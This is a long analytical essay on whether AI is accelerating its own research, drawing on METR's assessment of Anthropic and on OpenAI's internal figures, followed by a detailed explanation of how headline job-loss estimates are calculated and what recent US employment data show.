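The best outside evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR held about 15 interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data (including training compute, headcount, spending on agents and the benchmark scores of unreleased models). METR put the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff on the work. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

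METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had previously published because it includes newer internal models. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its earlier pace.

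Overall, METR judges, partly from interviews and other internal data, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. In a German translation reposted by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR attributes the estimate to most of the staff on the project and mentions considerable internal disagreement.

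The 1.9 estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its rivals tune theirs more closely to benchmarks. METR also concedes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any normal year look fast. Naam argues that much of the publicly visible acceleration was Anthropic catching up. But METR's estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further recently and the index has sometimes understated practical effects.

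OpenAI is a useful comparison because its researchers also rely heavily on agents. Its internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is only 17% faster. The periods overlap, so the comparison probably understates any recent change, but it suggests that part of the 1.9 is specific to Anthropic.

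Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster too. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. His reason is plausible, but while readers can examine the benchmark trend, they have to take the stronger case on trust.

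### How much of the speedup AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings are partly compatible, because a company can spend more on staff, data and small experiments without scaling up its training runs any faster. But METR's guess leaves only about 20% for everything except AI, which is hard to reconcile with those inputs explaining much of the acceleration.

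That guess also affects the meaning of the headline figure. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be running at 1.2 times its old rate. AI would therefore be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast.

METR's estimate can therefore be consistent with Anthropic's earlier statements. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company judged in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In September it again found no sustained doubling of its research speed caused by AI, although it estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

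Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

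The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has since crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as well. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

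Even if Cotra is right, AI can't yet carry out the loop Good described without people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. It found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress within 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

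According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a large speedup, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. That makes it harder to dismiss METR's finding as one its staff set out to confirm.

### The companies' own measures

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in a post that thezvi quotes. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The projection is weakest near full automation. By Amdahl's law, the work that isn't sped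 up limits the overall speedup, so the last tenth matters enormously, and the rise from 1% to 26% is little evidence of how hard that tenth will be.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

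According to OpenAI's November figures, each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices. These figures measure activity, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that they don't independently establish faster scientific progress. OpenAI also warns that success rates may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they delegate to agents.

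A survey question is more informative than the bills. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate happens to match the figure implied by METR's guess about Anthropic, but it is based only on opinions about a hypothetical trade. It also covers only people's output, while research depends on chips too.

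OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models came from. The pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said they had developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

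METR's latest tests of public models also found judgement to be a weakness. Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research, so if models stay this bad at it, the work people have to do will still limit the pace of research, however fast the coding gets.

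### Thorstad on diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argued systematically against Good's argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), before any of these measurements existed. His main objection is that ideas get harder to find. Engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years for decades, but economists have found that keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the growth model, that means a large β. Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and that chips and energy are physically limited.

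He also doubts that better inputs produce equally large gains in intelligence. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady pace while their computing power grew exponentially. By analogy, AI software could become a thousand times more efficient without the system becoming a thousand times more intelligent in any useful sense.

Defenders of Good can answer that chips did keep improving, because the number of researchers kept growing. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, while a company can make as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips can run. Thorstad's argument is also strongest against the claim that growth will continue until machines are far beyond us. AI might need only a few years of unusually fast progress to overtake the best humans.

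METR started from a position close to Thorstad's, expecting no marked acceleration because diminishing returns meant that some input would have to grow remarkably fast. Its finding therefore counts against the strongest form of his doubt, although one year at one company can't establish that the acceleration will last. The finding also doesn't resolve his concern about bottlenecks, particularly since Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

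### Naam on minutes instead of hours

Naam has estimated the gap between the forecasts and real research. By his calculation, AI reaches 80% success only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after an adjustment in AI's favour for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario's figures are more than 100 times too high.

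An agent that is reliable for only 16 minutes can't run a research programme, so this is strong evidence against the idea that AI research is already close to running itself. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Those would take about 20 months at one doubling every four months, or longer at the slower pace Naam finds in real work.

Naam's evidence also doesn't contradict METR's main finding, because the speedup there comes from AI working with people. A researcher can benefit a lot from an assistant that needs checking every 15 minutes, especially when several run at once. Naam's figures do cast doubt on the next step, in which people are no longer involved and research effort starts to rise with the efficiency of the software.

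### Klainerman on loops and concepts

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, argues that improving parts of an AI system is very different from creating a self-sustaining process. He accepts that there are impressive examples of such improvements. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train its own language model, but people designed the framework in each case.

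He compares this with attempts to make life in a laboratory. Chemists have produced many of a cell's components, but nobody has assembled them into a living cell. Reactions that work separately can fail when other compounds are present, and the difficulty is getting the parts to sustain one another.

The comparison is a good reason not to infer a working loop from a list of its components. But unlike a half-assembled cell, which does nothing, a half-automated AI laboratory already produces better models, with people doing the remaining work. The company can hand tasks to AI one at a time and take them back if the results get worse. The whole loop therefore doesn't have to start working at once, though AI may never be able to do the last task.

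Klainerman also doubts that AI could produce a new conceptual framework, because it searches for ways to meet objectives that people give it, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code. He asks, "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" He thinks proving theorems is no substitute for new concepts. Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree, but Galois explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. Klainerman therefore expects major advances in AI that need new ideas to remain human work for the foreseeable future.

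Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, disagrees. He predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November doesn't settle their dispute, since Klainerman had already accepted that AI could prove famous conjectures.

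AI research may also need fewer Galois-like ideas than mathematics. Much of the work is making training cheaper or models more accurate, and a computer can measure both. Many small improvements could add up to large advances without a new paradigm. If progress does require new concepts, the best evidence so far on whether AI can supply them is what OpenAI's researchers told the company about their own models. It mostly supports Klainerman, but a few ideas in GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out of conversations with Codex, are an exception. One researcher interviewed had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

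## Jobs: how the figures in the millions are calculated

Predictions about jobs could come true without superintelligence, because AI doesn't have to outsmart a clerk to take over part of the clerk's work. The most quoted figure, 300 million jobs, comes from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, published in March 2023 by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, economists at Goldman Sachs. It is an estimate of exposure, meaning how much of today's work AI could do or speed up, converted into full-time jobs. The same economists gave a much lower figure for the number of people who would lose their jobs.

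### From office tasks to 300 million jobs

They started with O*NET, a US database that describes the tasks in more than 900 occupations. Of its 39 general work activities, they judged that AI could automate 13, including processing information, scheduling and administration. O*NET also rates difficulty from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could handle anything up to 4. Completing tax forms for a small business is a 4, while ruling on a complicated motion in court is a 6. They excluded occupations with a lot of outdoor or physical work.

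An occupation's exposure *E* is then the weighted share of its work that AI could do:

$$E = \frac{\sum_t w_t x_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here *w* is the weight of activity *t*, based on its importance and complexity, and *x* is 1 if AI could do it and 0 if not. For example, an invented job, catalogue writer, might consist of writing product descriptions for online shops (weight 5), negotiating with suppliers (3) and photographing the goods (2). If AI could do only the writing, the job's exposure would be 5 out of 10, or 50%.

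The economists averaged over all occupations, weighted by the number of people in each, and got about a quarter of US work. The share was 46% in office and administrative support and 6% in construction. For the world, they adjusted for each country's mix of industries, assumed no effect on farming in emerging economies, and got 18%. Three hundred million is 18% of about 1.7 billion jobs, but more than 3 billion people work worldwide. The 1.7 billion may cover only the "major economies" that The National (2023) mentions.

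Converting work into jobs makes the result easy to misread. If AI could do a quarter of each of four accountants' work, the calculation counts one full-time job, but all four still have three-quarters of their work to do. The National reported that AI "could cost the world" the jobs counted this way, where the economists had written "expose".

The estimate also depends little on how capable AI becomes. Raising the difficulty limit from 4 to 6 increases the exposed share of US work only from 25% to 27%, because the 26 excluded activities, which include creative thinking and decision-making, stay excluded. Adding robots that do physical work raises the share to 35%.

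### Goldman's own estimate of displacement

Hatzius and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that AI would probably replace people in jobs with an exposure of at least 50%, assist people in jobs with an exposure of 10% to 49%, and not affect the rest. On these assumptions, AI would replace 7% of US employment and assist 63%. They expected most displaced workers to find new jobs that were only slightly less productive. The cut-off is crude, because lowering catalogue writers' exposure from 50% to 49% would change the number counted as replaced from all of them to none.

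Joseph Briggs, one of the economists, has revised the figure several times. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) put displacement at 6–7% of the US workforce, with a range of 3–14% under different assumptions. The latest figure, from a note of 22 October 2026, is up to 9%. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Briggs expects slower hiring to reduce employment by another 3%.

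According to iProUP's *Goldman Sachs estima cuántos trabajadores serán reemplazados por la IA*, each percentage point of productivity growth from new technology has in the past raised job destruction by a total of 0.5 to 0.6 points over two years. Goldman expects AI to raise productivity by 15%, and multiplying 15 by 0.6 gives the 9% figure. Using 0.5 instead would give 7.5%.

Briggs had already assumed a 15% productivity gain in 2025, so the increase from 6–7% to 9% doesn't mean he now expects more of AI. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs prevé que la IA desplace a uno de cada once* (2026) attributes much of the increase to a change of measure. The earlier estimate was of people unemployed at one time, while the new one is of jobs destroyed over the whole transition, including those of people who quickly find another job. The headline of PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US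 Jobs* (2026) omits this distinction. In June, Briggs had described the same 15 million people as workers who would move to new positions.

Fifteen million displaced workers over ten years is also less dramatic when compared with normal job turnover. Briggs said on Goldman Sachs's podcast that the American economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. Creating 5% more jobs would add 1.5 million a year, enough to absorb everyone displaced. He expects AI to raise unemployment by less than one percentage point in any year.

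That holds only if the losses are spread out, and his October note gives reason to doubt that they will be. Lichtenberg reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs has stayed stable in good times and dropped in recessions. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that the national unemployment rate rose. If a third of the 15 million losses came in one recession year, about 3% of the workforce would lose their jobs.

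### Why the same jobs can give 47% or 9%

In a famous estimate that preceded the 300 million figure, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford calculated in 2013 that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained an algorithm on these labels and on O*NET ratings for abilities that machines lacked, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. They used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable, and counted everyone in an occupation above 70% as at high risk.

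Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in 2016 that people with the same job title do different things. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of those clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Arntz's team therefore used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks. They built on Frey and Osborne's judgements of what machines could do and kept the 70% threshold, but found only 9% of US jobs at high risk. Most of the difference between 47% and 9% therefore comes from how the two teams described jobs rather than from disagreement about technology.

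In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, estimated how many work tasks language models could speed up. They counted a task as exposed if a model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. Human annotators and GPT-4 rated the tasks by this rule, judging separately what a model could do alone and with additional software. The researchers found that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half exposed. About 15% of all tasks were exposed with the model alone, and roughly half were exposed with software built on top of it.

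This definition makes exposure a particularly poor measure of job loss, because a person who finishes a task in half the time is still doing it. The ratings are also subjective. The annotators knew language models well, but not most of the occupations they rated.

The International Monetary Fund's figure of almost 40% of world employment, published in January 2024, counts whole jobs. The IMF's economists took an existing index of how closely AI's abilities match those needed in each occupation, and treated occupations above the median as highly exposed. They then estimated in which of these occupations AI would help workers rather than replace them, based on factors such as the consequences of mistakes and the need for face-to-face contact. In advanced economies, where about 60% of jobs are exposed, they expected roughly half of those to benefit.

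| Headline figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 47% (Frey and Osborne) | US jobs in occupations with at least a 70% probability of being automatable |
| 9% (Arntz and co-authors) | US jobs above the same threshold, using individual workers' own tasks |
| 300 million (Hatzius and colleagues) | Work that AI could do, converted into full-time jobs |
| 80% (*GPTs are GPTs*) | US workers with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed |
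| Almost 40% (International Monetary Fund) | Jobs worldwide in occupations with above-median exposure |
| Up to 9% (Lichtenberg, on Goldman's latest note) | US workers displaced over about ten years, including those who find new jobs |

### What happens to 100,000 catalogue writers

If there are 100,000 catalogue writers and their exposure is 50%, they add 50,000 full-time jobs to a total like Goldman's. The number of jobs actually lost depends on whether automation is profitable, whether customers buy more when prices fall, whether new tasks appear, and how quickly firms adopt the technology.

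A firm will automate a task only if AI costs less than a person, including the cost of the software, its installation and the checking of its work. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who has studied these costs, says on the Goldman Sachs podcast that a system accurate enough for the job is often too expensive to run. AI also needs the right information. An AI medical assistant, for example, can't give useful advice without access to private records. If 30% of the catalogue writers' work is cheaper to automate, firms could produce the same number of descriptions with 70,000 writers.

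But the descriptions are now cheaper. If their price falls by 20% and shops order 10% more, the firms need 77,000 writers. If shops order 60% more instead, the firms need 112,000, and employment grows even though AI does part of every job. Economists call this response the elasticity of demand, and it varies widely between products. For example, people might want far more software if it became cheaper, but are unlikely to want many more tax returns.

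Adoption may also create new tasks, such as checking the AI's descriptions for false claims and producing separate versions for customers' AI shopping assistants. If these tasks create work for 8,000 people, total employment would be 85,000, so full adoption would eliminate 15,000 jobs.

Hatzius and colleagues cite research by the economist David Autor and co-authors, who found that 60% of American workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. They also cite a less encouraging study by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, and Pascual Restrepo. It found that the work lost to automation and the work created by new tasks roughly balanced in the first decades after the Second World War, but that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created work for them.

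Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, gives a deeper reason to doubt that the past will repeat itself. He describes an economy with AGI and capable robots by the equation

$$Y = A\,F(K,\,L+M)$$

where *Y* is output, *A* technology, *K* ordinary capital, *L* human labour and *M* machines. Because *L* and *M* are simply added together, a machine can replace a person in any task, including tasks that nobody has invented yet. New work would then be no protection, since employers could give it to machines as well, and people could not earn more than the machines cost. The argument is sound if machines really can do everything. For the systems of late 2026, with their uneven abilities, it describes a possible future and not the present labour market.

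Finally, adoption takes time. If firms employing 40% of the catalogue writers automate within five years, 6,000 jobs will go, ignoring any business those firms win from slower rivals. That is 6% of the occupation, compared with its exposure of 50%. If 5% of the writers retire or leave every year, firms could make the whole reduction by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

Hatzius and colleagues point out that the productivity booms from electric motors and personal computers began about 20 years after the inventions, when roughly half of American businesses had adopted them. By October 2026, 23% of US establishments were using AI in their regular work, according to Infobae. AEI, an American think tank, says firms have to change their processes, equipment and skills to benefit from AI, rather than simply add it to what they already do. However, software spreads faster than electric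 wiring, and agents that can operate existing programs may reduce the reorganising needed.

Different assumptions would change the result for the same occupation. If it were profitable to automate all the exposed work, demand stayed flat, no new tasks appeared and every firm adopted AI, 50,000 jobs would disappear. With the large increase in orders and the same new tasks, full adoption would add 20,000 jobs. The exposure score is 50% in both cases. Anyone who converts such a score directly into a number of lost jobs is implicitly making all four assumptions of the first case.

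Pay may also change in the opposite direction from employment. On the podcast, Thompson contrasts taxi drivers with proofreaders. Knowing the routes was the expert part of driving a taxi, and once satellite navigation took that over, many more people could do the job and wages fell. Spell-checkers took over the easy part of proofreading, so fewer proofreaders remained, but they did harder work and earned more.

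### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Acemoglu approached the question from productivity instead. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. For modest changes, the economy's productivity gain is the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. He used four inputs:

- Tasks making up 19.9% of the economy are exposed to AI, based on the ratings by Eloundou and co-authors.
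- Firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, a share he took from a study by Thompson's group of tasks that computer vision could do.
- AI saves 27% of labour costs on the affected tasks, the average of two experiments. In one, ChatGPT made writing tasks 40% faster, and in the other, an AI assistant made customer-support staff 14% more productive.
- Labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks.

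Multiplying them gives

$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

or a gain of 0.66% over ten years, less than 0.07% a year. This is a gain in total factor productivity, which is output from a given amount of labour and capital. The first two inputs alone give 4.6% of tasks, which matches Acemoglu's continuing forecast that AI will replace less than 5% of work in the next ten years. He repeated it in a July 2026 essay, translated in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026).

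Some of these inputs describe early models. The writing experiment used the first version of ChatGPT, and the customer-support assistant was older still. The profitability estimate isn't about language models at all. An average of two experiments is also a weak basis for a forecast about the whole economy.

More recent estimates change some inputs much more than others. Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong estimated in January 2026 that AI could automate 25% of work hours, according to Fortune (2026). Using this instead of 19.9% raises the gain only to 0.83%. Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that Claude reduced the time needed for users' tasks by about 80%. Using that figure for the savings as well raises the gain to 2.5%. If firms also found it profitable to automate half of the exposed tasks rather than 23%, the gain would be about 5%.

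Both of those changes are generous. Claude itself estimated the time savings, and the 80% leaves out the time people spend checking its answers after the conversation. The 50% is purely an assumption, because the share of tasks worth automating has the least evidence of any input. Still, the result is a weak upper limit, because plausible inputs can raise it eightfold. Goldman's 15% remains higher, but it refers to labour productivity, which firms can also raise by giving each worker more equipment.

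Another weakness is that the formula covers only savings on existing tasks, leaving out new products and any effect of AI on the pace of research. If AI speeds up discovery in medicine or engineering as well as its own development, productivity could keep growing long after firms have automated today's office tasks. Acemoglu's number is therefore best read as an estimate of what AI can save on current work within ten years.

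In the essay that Huxiu translates, Acemoglu replies that a good model does not necessarily make a useful product. He points out that speech-recognition software was already 95% accurate in 1997 but brought consumers little benefit for two decades. On the Goldman Sachs podcast, he says AI still lacks reliable, easy-to-use applications for large employers. He thinks programming is an exception because programmers are experts who can check the results. He expects net job losses of less than 2–4% over five years, but larger ones over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing mainly in replacing workers.

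But a small productivity gain wouldn't guarantee small job losses. If AI is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, firms save little, prices hardly fall, and there is little new demand to create other jobs. Acemoglu's low estimate is therefore compatible with his recent warning to CBS that US unemployment could triple within a decade in the worst case, as reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*. The rate would then be almost 13%, based on the 4.2% given for June 2026 in Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact*.

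## Jobs: what employment data show so far

Dario Amodei's forecast of May 2025 is about as bad as Acemoglu's worst case, but is for an earlier date. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrases him as saying that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (between May 2026 and May 2030). Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay.

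Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, made his 18-month forecast in February 2026, earlier than the May headline suggests, so its deadline falls between February and August 2027. He also claimed less than the headline did. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying that "most of those tasks will be fully automated", meaning the computer work of people such as lawyers, accountants and project managers. Michael Davis, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (2026), thinks even this sounds grander than it is, because the tasks Suleyman has in mind are mostly rote, such as filling in spreadsheets and looking things up.

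Of the two forecasts, only Amodei's is about jobs disappearing, so it is the one that employment figures can test.

### Unemployment at 4%

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. New claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. Employers had 1.09 open jobs for every unemployed person.

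The same month's payroll figures look worse, with employers cutting 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), retirements and the Trump administration's immigration crackdown have shrunk the supply of workers, so the economy may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Employers still added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, compared with 9,700 in 2025.

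A shrinking workforce can also hide job losses, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that the labour force fell by about 1.04 million over the year. If AI had driven out all of them and they were still counted as unemployed, the unemployment rate would be 4.6%. Counting all 5.5 million people outside the labour force who say they want a job would bring it to about 7%, although some people are always in that position. A rate of 10% would require about 10 million more unemployed people than there are now, and a rate of 20% would require about 27 million more.

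National totals also combine losses with gains. The boom in AI investment has increased hiring in factories and construction, which together added 21,000 jobs in November. This hiring could be hiding some office job losses. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune sees a sharp tension between his view and Amodei's warnings, but both men could be right, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei's forecast runs to 2030.

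### Yale's measure of the occupational mix

Unemployment could stay low while AI pushed people out of office work and into other jobs. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, therefore tracks how workers are spread across occupations. A common index for such changes is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|s_i(t) - s_i(0)\right|$$

where *s* is the share of workers in occupation *i*, now and at the starting date. If clerks fall from 10% of workers to 7% and nurses rise from 5% to 8%, *D* is 3%, because 3% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

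Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with earlier periods of technological change. They reasoned in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations at greatest risk, but they found broad stability. The mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but they judged that the difference was not large and "predates the widespread introduction of AI", as quoted in Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). The Lab's 2026 work again finds little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment.

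This is good evidence against mass displacement so far, but it could easily miss the losses that most worry Amodei. A law firm that keeps its experienced paralegals and stops hiring new ones barely changes the share of paralegals in the workforce. The Lab uses the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey that includes too few people of any one age in any one occupation to reliably show such a drop in hiring.

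### The 19% gap among workers aged 22 to 25

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms, to follow a fixed set of employers with 3.5 to 5 million workers. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, using the task ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

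Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers also didn't dismiss young people from exposed jobs at a higher rate. They hired fewer of them.

The 19% is a gap in employment between two groups, not the share of young workers who have lost their jobs. A graduate who can't get office work and takes a warehouse job widens the gap from both sides, because employment falls in one group and rises in the other. Total employment at ages 22–25 fell by only 1.9%, although employment in the whole sample grew by 6%. This age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the entire gap amounts to at most 1.2% of all the jobs in it. A large effect on beginners can therefore be consistent with Yale's finding of stability.

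The gap is growing, but more slowly than the study's headline figures suggest, because the 13% and then 16% reported in earlier versions came from a different method. Measured the same way throughout, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. At that pace, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. To reach the half that Amodei forecast, it would have to widen much faster, even on the generous assumption that he meant this kind of gap when he spoke of jobs being wiped out.

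Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and some of their own checks weaken the case that it did. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation halves this to 9 points. Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 points of their relative decline since mid-2020 reversed that boom. Their relative employment then fell well below its pre-boom level.

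The ADP sample may also overstate the gap nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, the same comparison gives a gap of 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. So the finding is most believable for private-sector office work, which is what Amodei was talking about.

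The best evidence that AI is involved comes from comparing occupations by how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, with no similar decline in those where they mostly work with the model. A general slump in graduate hiring would not obviously produce that pattern.

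### Remote work as the rival explanation

Most jobs that AI can do are also jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that earlier studies attributed effects of remote work to AI. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Across occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work is 0.77. Software developers, for example, rank near the top on both measures, and electricians near the bottom.

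A simplified version of their main equation is

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_R R_i P_t + \beta_A A_i P_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

In this equation, *y* is the percentage of new hires in group *i* who are junior, *R* is exposure to remote work, *A* is exposure to AI, and *P* is 1 from 2023 onwards and 0 before. The α and δ terms account for permanent differences between groups and changes that affect everyone, and ε is what remains unexplained. Leaving out *R* would make the estimate of β for AI include any effect of remote work, because the same occupations score highly on both.

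When Lambert and Schindler include only exposure to AI or only exposure to remote work in their model, a difference of two standard deviations in exposure between occupations predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they include both, the estimate for remote work persists, but the estimate for AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

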